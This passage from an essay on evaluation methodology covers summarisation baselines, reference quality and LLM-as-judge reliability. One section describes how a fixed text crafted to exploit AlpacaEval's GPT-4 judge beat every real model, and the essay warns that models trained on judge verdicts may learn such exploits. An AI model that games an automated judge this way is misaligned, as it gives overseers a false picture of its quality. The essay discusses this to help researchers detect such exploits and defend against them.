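This would put a model trained on Reddit posts above T5, which was trained on news, and above lead-3 at its full length. The smaller RLHF model's estimate is even higher, at 6.75, although its actual summaries scored lower than the larger model's. At lead-3's length of 475 characters, the larger model's estimate is 7.86, which is above the scale's maximum of 7.

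The RLHF models rarely wrote summaries close to 314 characters long. The larger model's lengths had a standard deviation of 30 characters, so 314 is more than four and a half standard deviations above its average. Its slope of 0.87 describes the benefit of going from, say, 150 to 200 characters, where an extra clause may supply a missing fact. The data don't show that the next hundred characters would help as much. Lead-3's adjustment is safer because 314 characters is only about 1.4 standard deviations below its average, so some of its summaries were that short.

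OpenAI reports that, after controlling for length, raters scored the larger RLHF model's news summaries above the references. Adjusting the model's summaries to a longer length supports this, but adjusting the references down to 175 characters, which is within their normal range, gives the references a score of 5.35 and the model 5.25. Because the result depends on which summaries are adjusted, the claim needs a direct test at equal lengths.

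Such a test would have been easy for lead-3. Its sentences averaged about 158 characters, so the first two together would have been almost exactly as long as the references. Rating lead-2 on the same articles would have given a direct measurement instead of the regression's estimate.

### Reading the lopsided cases

In 20 of 143 cases, raters scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that the references did so badly in these cases, so they read the raters' written explanations and found them reasonable.

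Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were written as highlights for news sites, and their writers could assume that readers had seen the headline. The dataset doesn't include the headlines, so raters saw summaries that sometimes left out the main event.

In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, one reference begins "the incident occurred on april 7" and gives the American and Russian accounts of where a plane was flying, but leaves out what the incident was. The expert raters gave it 2.0 out of 5 for coherence. The dataset's creators had also joined bullet points into paragraphs, which made many references disjointed.

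Because the news references had started as bullet points, the 2020 raters were told to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences flowed when judging news summaries, but lead-3 still won.

Leaving out the 20 cases that lead-3 won by a wide margin would have narrowed the 0.69-point gap by about half a point. But removing only one side's big wins always helps the other side. The references won by a similar margin in seven cases. Removing those too would leave a gap of roughly 0.4, assuming the sample had the same average gap as the full results. The bad references were therefore an important cause of lead-3's win, but probably not the only one.

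The reading also lacked a comparison group. The paper counts omissions and additions only in the 20 references that lost badly, so it is unclear how common these faults were among references that tied or won. The readers were the study's own researchers and knew how the raters had voted. The explanation is still plausible, since the faults are easy to recognise. A team repeating the exercise could solve both problems by mixing in 20 references that did well and hiding the scores.

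Length and omissions are also hard to separate, because a reference that omits the main event is usually shorter than one that includes it. Some of the advantage that the regression attributes to lead-3's length may therefore come from its including the main event.

The third explanation also has support. Lead-3 scored 6.23 out of 7, higher than both T5 and the references, so raters thought its summaries were good, not only better than the alternatives. The first three sentences of an ordinary news article summarize it well if a summary of that length is acceptable. Stiennon and colleagues thought that even a tie between lead-3 and the references would cast doubt on whether this dataset needs sophisticated methods.

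### Why the opening did badly on Reddit

On Reddit posts, simple extracts did poorly with the 2020 raters. In one published example, a woman asks how to apologise to her boss after forgetting to hand in her schedule. The extract, which is the first two sentences of her post, gives her age and her boss's age and says that she has two jobs, but doesn't mention the mistake. A rater gave it 7 for accuracy and 7 for coherence, but 4 for coverage and 3 overall. The writer's own summary got 6 overall. A rater who checked only for copied text would have rated the extract much higher.

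In the 2019 study, lead-3 had beaten the Reddit references on 97% of posts. The raters were better trained by the time this result reversed, but much else had also changed, so their training may not explain the reversal.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts tested | First three sentences | Title, or first two sentences |
| Length of models' summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |
| References | No length limit reported | 24 to 48 tokens, with profanity and follow-up notes filtered out |
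| Posts | Cut off after 500 tokens | Selected forums only, with posts over 512 tokens removed |
| Printed instructions | Four short points | Six qualities in rough order of importance |
| Judgment | Choice by majority of three raters | Score from 1 to 7 |
| Rater management | Very fast turnaround | Large batches, regular feedback, hourly pay |

The length of the extract may matter a great deal. The team tested its reward models, trained on the 2020 raters' choices, on pairs of references and extracts. The larger model scored the reference above the first two sentences in 74% of pairs, but above the first three in only 56%. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for raters, and this one favoured long summaries more than people did, but the result suggests that lead-3 would have done better in 2020 than the shorter extracts did.

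Filtering probably also helped the references. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and the 2019 references included some that short, such as the one about Emma. The reward model scored the discarded references just over 0.5 lower on average on the Bradley–Terry scale. Lead-3's 97% corresponds to an advantage of 3.48 on that scale, and reducing it by 0.5 gives about 95%. Filtering alone therefore seems too weak to explain the reversal, though the reward model had not been trained on references that short and may have underestimated how bad they were.

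Cutting off long posts could also have hurt the 2019 references. People wrote these summaries from the whole post, so a reference might mention something from the part that was cut. A rater who saw only the shortened post would take this for an invented fact, which raters were told was the mark of a bad summary.

Regardless of how diligent raters were, the newer instructions changed what they looked for by asking whether the summary served the same purpose as the post. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships or relationship advice, and many such posts give background before asking their question. A rater told to look for the writer's purpose will mark down a summary that copies the opening and never reaches the question, while a rater told only to look for a useful and accurate summary may not.

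The careful training probably helped, but the two studies can't show how much. The team could have isolated its effect by asking the 2020 raters to judge some of the 2019 pairs under the original instructions. If lead-3 had still won 97% of them, the 2019 result would not have been due to the raters.

### Commissioning better references

If the references are poor, the most direct remedy is to pay for new ones. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) did this for CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They had first asked crowd workers to rate the existing references alongside summaries from a dozen language models, and most of the models scored higher than the references.

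A copied opening can beat human-written highlights in one dataset and look fabricated in another, depending on what the raters see. In XSum, each reference summary is the opening of a BBC article, but the dataset's creators removed that opening from the article, so its facts often appear nowhere in the remaining text. Raters judged only 37% of these references to be faithful to the article.

For the new references, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers who had experience with blog posts or product descriptions and had passed a trial round. For each of 100 articles, three of the writers wrote a summary of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $4, so the writers' fees for all 300 came to about $1,200. The table compares the new and old references with GPT-3 Instruct Davinci, the best model in the study, using results averaged over both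 datasets.

| | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| New references | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Against the old references, the model looked far better than human writers. Against the new ones, it was about level.

The team then had raters compare the model's summaries with the freelancers' directly, after adjusting the model's prompt so that both sets averaged just over 50 words. The raters were evenly split overall, but individual raters consistently favoured either the model or the freelancers. Their agreement on which summary was better overall was only 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on which summary contained more information was higher, at 0.32, so the raters weren't simply careless.

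The model copied about 12 words at a time from the original text, while the freelancers copied about two. One rater who had also worked as a writer on the project rarely copied in their own summaries, yet preferred the model's 57% of the time. Raters who favor copied text are therefore not always taking a shortcut, since some people who write in their own words still prefer to read something closer to the original.

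Zhang and colleagues didn't include lead-3, so their study doesn't show whether the new references would beat it. A fair comparison would need to cut the article's opening to about 50 words, since the usual three sentences run to about 80. Any team that replaces its references should run the baseline again, because references rated higher than the old ones may still not beat it.

The supervised model may need replacing too. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 given only a short instruction with two models trained on the standard summarisation datasets. Raters strongly preferred GPT-3. The model trained on XSum at first produced very poor summaries for about 30% of the BBC articles, including one that read like a photo credit. The researchers traced this to missing opening sentences in its training data. In the study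 by Zhang and colleagues, showing Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples lowered the share of faithful summaries from 97% to 77%. A model that beats a supervised model trained on bad references may have won mostly because it didn't learn their faults.

New references aren't always necessary. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the CNN/Daily Mail highlights may work well beside a headline on a news site. If the product will also show its summaries beside headlines, an easier fix is to show raters the headline.

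### Choosing what to change

The table matches common results of these checks to a response.

| What the checks find | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers reverse many of the baseline's wins, or useless copied text also wins | Raters used a shortcut | Change the instructions and the training, then repeat the test |
| Careful readers agree with the raters, and references that lose have faults that winners lack | The references are poor | Replace the references, or show raters the context they were written for |
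| The baseline scores near the top of the scale and holds its own against good new references | The rule is good at the task | Adopt the rule, or use it as the standard a new system has to beat |
| The rule is good, but the team wants to measure a skill the rule doesn't need | The task is too easy for this purpose | Change the task |
| Careful readers disagree with each other, but each is consistent | Readers want different things | Specify who the output is for, and report results by rater |

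Researchers should establish what raters were asked to judge before checking whether they used a shortcut, because a shortcut is a mistake only relative to some standard. Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave raters no definition of quality and asked them to choose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. This is a reasonable way to measure what readers like, but researchers who use it can't call a preference for copied sentences an error. They can only ask raters for their reasons, as Goyal and colleagues did by requesting a written justification for each choice.

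Researchers can also change the instructions to get the answer they want. If the repairs team tells raters to mark down anything copied from a website, its search baseline will lose, but users may still be happy with the copied advice. The new instructions should be based on what users need, and the report should include the results under both the old and new instructions.

Because lead-3 is strong on news, Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts instead, where copying the opening is a poor strategy, and used news only to test whether the skill transferred. That made sense for research on training methods, but a news site that wants summaries for its app might respond to the same result by printing the first three sentences and saving the cost of a model.

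Lead-3 also changes the interpretation of the transfer result. The paper describes the larger RLHF model's news summaries as almost matching the references, which is accurate, since the model scored 5.25 and the references 5.54. But the references scored well below lead-3. The model's summaries were much shorter than either, so they might still be the best choice for a reader with room for only one or two sentences. Testing that would require a baseline of the same length, such as the article's first sentence.

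### Scores that put the baseline at zero

Researchers sometimes combine a baseline and a reference into one scale, with the baseline at 0% and the reference at 100%. A system's score is then its share of the way from one to the other:

Share = (system − baseline)/(reference − baseline)

If the baseline scores 3, the reference 6 and the system 5, the share is 2/3, or 67%. This is easy to read, and it works as long as the reference is clearly better than the baseline.

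On the 2020 news ratings, it isn't. T5 scored 5.92, lead-3 scored 6.23 and the references scored 5.54, so T5's share is

(5.92 − 6.23)/(5.54 − 6.23) = (−0.31)/(−0.69) = 45%

A reader would conclude that T5 had come less than halfway to human quality, even though raters had scored it above the human references. The reader's conclusions about the other systems would be just as wrong.

| System | Quality | Share of the way from lead-3 to the references |
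|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 6.23 | 0% |
| T5 | 5.92 | 45% |
| References | 5.54 | 100% |
| Supervised model trained on news | 5.40 | 120% |
| Larger RLHF model | 5.25 | 142% |
| Smaller RLHF model | 4.86 | 199% |

The ranking is reversed because the denominator is negative. Every loss of quality raises the score, and the smaller RLHF model appears twice as good as a human writer.

The scale is also unreliable when the baseline and the reference have similar scores. If we replace lead-3's score with its length-adjusted score of 5.68, the denominator shrinks to −0.14 and T5's share changes from 45% to −171%, although T5's rating hasn't changed. With a gap that small, sampling error could change the sign of the denominator and reverse the ranking.

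A team should check that the reference beats the baseline by a clear margin before reporting a model's score as a share of the gap between them. If it doesn't, the model's differences from the reference and the baseline are more informative when reported separately. For example, T5 scored 0.38 points above the references and 0.31 points below lead-3.

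## When a language model does the rating

Many preference tests now replace human raters with an LLM judge, which reads the question and both answers and returns a verdict. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a software library that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and several other tests this way, in 33 languages.

Using a language model as the rater can save money and time. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about $25 an hour. Each comparison took 12 minutes, because annotators answered five questions and gave written reasons, and so cost about $5. Reading a 2,000-token comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 costs one cent at the April 2026 prices listed by Norman, Rivera and Hughes in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that collecting enough votes for a new model on Chatbot Arena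 can take weeks or months, and that automatic rankings correlate highly with rankings based on votes.

That correlation is weak evidence about trivial baselines. The models on a leaderboard differ in many ways, so a judge and the public can rank them in the same order while giving quite different weight to length or layout. A good baseline isolates one such property, which is where the judge and the public are most likely to disagree.

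### Rechecking the baseline

Suppose the team with the household repairs model replaces its raters with a judge and gets these invented win rates against the tradespeople:

| | People | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 70% | 78% |
| Longest of eight drafts from an untuned model | 45% | 66% |

The trained model was 25 points ahead of the length baseline with human raters, but only 12 points ahead with the language model judge. If the team had kept the baseline's old score of 45% and rerun only its own model, the model's 78% would have looked like a bigger success than before.

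The easiest way to recheck a baseline is to give the judge the pairs that people have already voted on, in both orders. A team has to repeat this whenever it changes the judge or the judge's instructions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same test moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. In a separate set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Two judges can therefore give a baseline the same win rate while choosing it on different prompts. Before reading the cases a baseline won, a team should run the judge several times, then read the ones the baseline wins every time.

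The judge's explanations are less helpful than raters' explanations were in the 2020 summarisation study. Mikhailov and colleagues report that when a judge disagreed with the human label, people who saw only its explanation could still identify its verdict 87% of the time. The explanations usually fitted the judge's verdicts even though those verdicts were wrong by the annotators' standard.

If a baseline is made from a weaker model's answers, a judge from the same model family may favour it. Mikhailov and colleagues paired judges with models from their own families. In nine of the twelve pairings, the judge favoured the related model by 5 to 11 points, after allowing for the preferences of people and unrelated judges. If the repairs team builds its baseline from an older GPT model, it should use a judge from another company.

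### A fixed answer that beat every real model

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. A judge compares each entry's answers with those of a reference model, and a regression adjusts the win rate for length. In 2024 the judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

Zheng and colleagues submitted entries that returned the same text for every instruction. They first tried simple self-praise, such as claims that the response was accurate and complete, which won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a text specifically to exploit the judge, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. The length adjustment raised the text's win rate from 76.9% because the text was short.

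The paper assumes that people would never choose such a text, which is hard to doubt although nobody tested it.

Only the plain constants resemble the baselines a designer would normally run. The repairs team's fixed reply, for example, tests whether human raters and model judges reward cautious, general advice. The crafted text had no quality that a reader might value. Its 86.5% was evidence of a security flaw in the judge, not proof that GPT-4 preferred empty answers, and the results for the plain constants indicate that it had no such preference.

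Tuning a baseline can blur the line between a simple heuristic and an exploit of the judge. Choosing the best of ten fixed replies is reasonable, but using the judge's verdicts to choose among ten thousand may turn up a text that wins for reasons no reader could see. A sensible rule is to write every baseline as an answer to the user, with nothing addressed to the judge, and to show the winning version to a few people.

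Teams that run public leaderboards also need to test for exploits, because developers gain from a high rank. So do teams that train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model may learn to exploit a weakness that nobody was looking for. The risk is much lower in a small internal comparison of two finished models.

### What newer judges do better

The 86.5% belongs to a judge that is now three years old. Later studies have mostly looked for other faults. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and reported their agreement with human labels as Cohen's kappa:

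κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table compares MT-Bench, a test that uses experts' preferences between chatbot answers, with JudgeBench, a test that mostly uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Released | κ on MT-Bench | κ on JudgeBench |
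|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Newer judges are far better at recognising a correct answer but hardly any better at predicting which answer people will prefer. This may be partly because people disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do on MT-Bench. Still, a team that upgrades its judge shouldn't assume the new one will agree with its raters more often.

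The same judges look better in raw percentages. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between that figure and its κ of 0.51 to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of about a third, 84.9% would give

κ = (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The 84.9% figure excludes every pair that people called a tie. Ties probably account for much of the remaining gap, since judges tend to pick a winner in those pairs.

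Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily reliable either. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave almost identical verdicts across repeated runs of the test, but answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone. The five agreed with each other (κ of 0.46) more than with people (0.28).

### Length preferences by language and criterion

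PRIMEAPE is the most detailed comparison of how people and language-model judges respond to length. It has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator and twelve judges from 2024 and 2025 each chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Judges preferred the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did in 60.2%. These shares are adjusted for ties, so a criterion on which people nearly always declare a tie comes out near 50%.

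| Language | People | Judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +8.9 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +8.9 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +8.1 |
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +7.5 |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +3.1 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | −0.7 |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | −2.8 |

The judges' rates of choosing the longer response vary less between languages than the annotators' rates do. Both groups chose it most often in Hindi, where six of the twelve judges still exceeded the annotators' rate. Three small models gave many unusable verdicts, and without those models the Hindi and Yoruba differences are close to zero.

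| Criterion | People | Judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 59.4% | 65.9% | +6.5 |
| Truthfulness | 57.2% | 63.4% | +6.2 |
| Safety | 51.0% | 57.2% | +6.2 |
| Overall quality | 67.8% | 71.0% | +3.2 |
| Relevance | 65.4% | 66.8% | +1.4 |

Some of this comes from disagreement about ties. Annotators called 94.6% of pairs equally safe. When they called a tie and a judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, so a judge that rarely declares ties will seem to prefer longer responses even on questions where length hardly matters.

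Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In French, judges favoured the longer response 12.6 points more than people did on naturalness and 10.5 points less on relevance. The language comparisons are rough, since there were only 86 Spanish and 103 French pairs, one annotator labelled each pair, and the English responses came from older models. On overall quality, judges favoured the longer response almost exactly as often as people did when the two lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often when it was at least twice as long.

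Norman and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about English. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011. Four judges appear in both studies, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had a correlation of 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' study but favoured longer English responses 10.8 points more than people did in the other. The studies used different prompts and measures. Even so, correlations this close to zero are surprising, because better answers are often longer, and even an unbiased judge should choose longer ones somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues caution that they tried only one set of instructions.

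Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers can also depend on what the extra words contain. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred answers that had been expanded with filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. A Claude model in PRIMEAPE favoured longer responses more than people did, so a judge that prefers answers without filler may still favour longer ordinary answers. The repairs team should run its longest-of-eight and shortest-of-eight baselines with the judge it plans to use, in the language its customers speak.

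### A constant verdict as the judge's baseline

A language model judge should be compared with a trivial baseline of its own. The simplest is a rule that always gives the same verdict. If people prefer the repairs model to the tradespeople in 70% of comparisons, a rule that always picks the model agrees with them 70% of the time. A judge that agrees with 72% of the same votes is only two percentage points better, which is almost no evidence that it can tell good answers from bad ones.

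In PRIMEAPE, always giving the most common verdict for each language and criterion matched 66.0% of the human labels. Of the twelve judges, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 68.8%. GPT-5 scored 65.6%. The rule had an advantage because it took the most common verdicts from the test's own labels, but it had no information about any response.

The problem is easiest to see in *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to compare recordings of speech. One of its tests used a public set of English clips dubbed into Spanish, with 126 comparisons between dubbing systems. On voice, 80% of the human labels were ties, so a rule that always answers "tie" would match 80% of them.

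In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons with the same share of ties, A and B each win 10 and the other 80 are ties. The judge labels 60 of the 80 ties correctly and splits the other 20 evenly between A and B. It picks the correct winner in 16 of the 20 comparisons that have one and calls the other four ties.

| | Right on ties | Right on real winners | Raw agreement | κ | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
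| Always "tie" | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 29.6 |
| Judge | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76% | 0.47 | 65.9 |

The rule beats the judge on raw agreement, although it can never identify a better recording. Macro-F1 corrects this by giving A, B and tie equal weight. The F1 score for each verdict is twice the number of times the judge gave it correctly, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times people did. Macro-F1 is the average of the three scores. The constant rule, which always answers "tie", gets 2 × 80/(100 + 80) = 0.889 for ties and zero for A and B, an average of 0.296. With three verdicts, no constant rule can score above one third.

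On voice, no model beat the constant baseline, which is a very low standard because it gives the same verdict every time. The baseline scored 29.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.1 and the paper's three trained judges scored between 19.8 and 28.7. Random verdicts scored 25.8. The models probably chose winners too often. On the paper's own English–Japanese recordings, listeners declared a tie on the speaker's voice in 52% of comparisons, while Gemini did so in about 10%.

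The labels were also part of the problem. A single listener scored just 50.0 against the majority of the others, and only about 25 comparisons had a winner. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models can't compare voices, but this set couldn't support a claim that they can. On pronunciation, where ties were less dominant, the constant scored 25.9 and the four models scored between 45.0 and 53.8.

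κ has a weakness of its own, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out: it can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare, even if the judge handles that verdict well. If 98% of the comparisons in the example were ties, and the judge were still right on 75% of ties and 80% of real winners, its κ would drop from 0.47 to 0.09. Reporting those two percentages separately avoids the problem.

A judge should also have to beat simple rules other than a constant verdict, such as always choosing the more informative answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images. The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the pairs, so always choosing it would have been right about 68% of the time. The judges scored above 65%. When the researchers balanced the data so that this rule would be right half the time, the judges' accuracy fell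 to just above chance.
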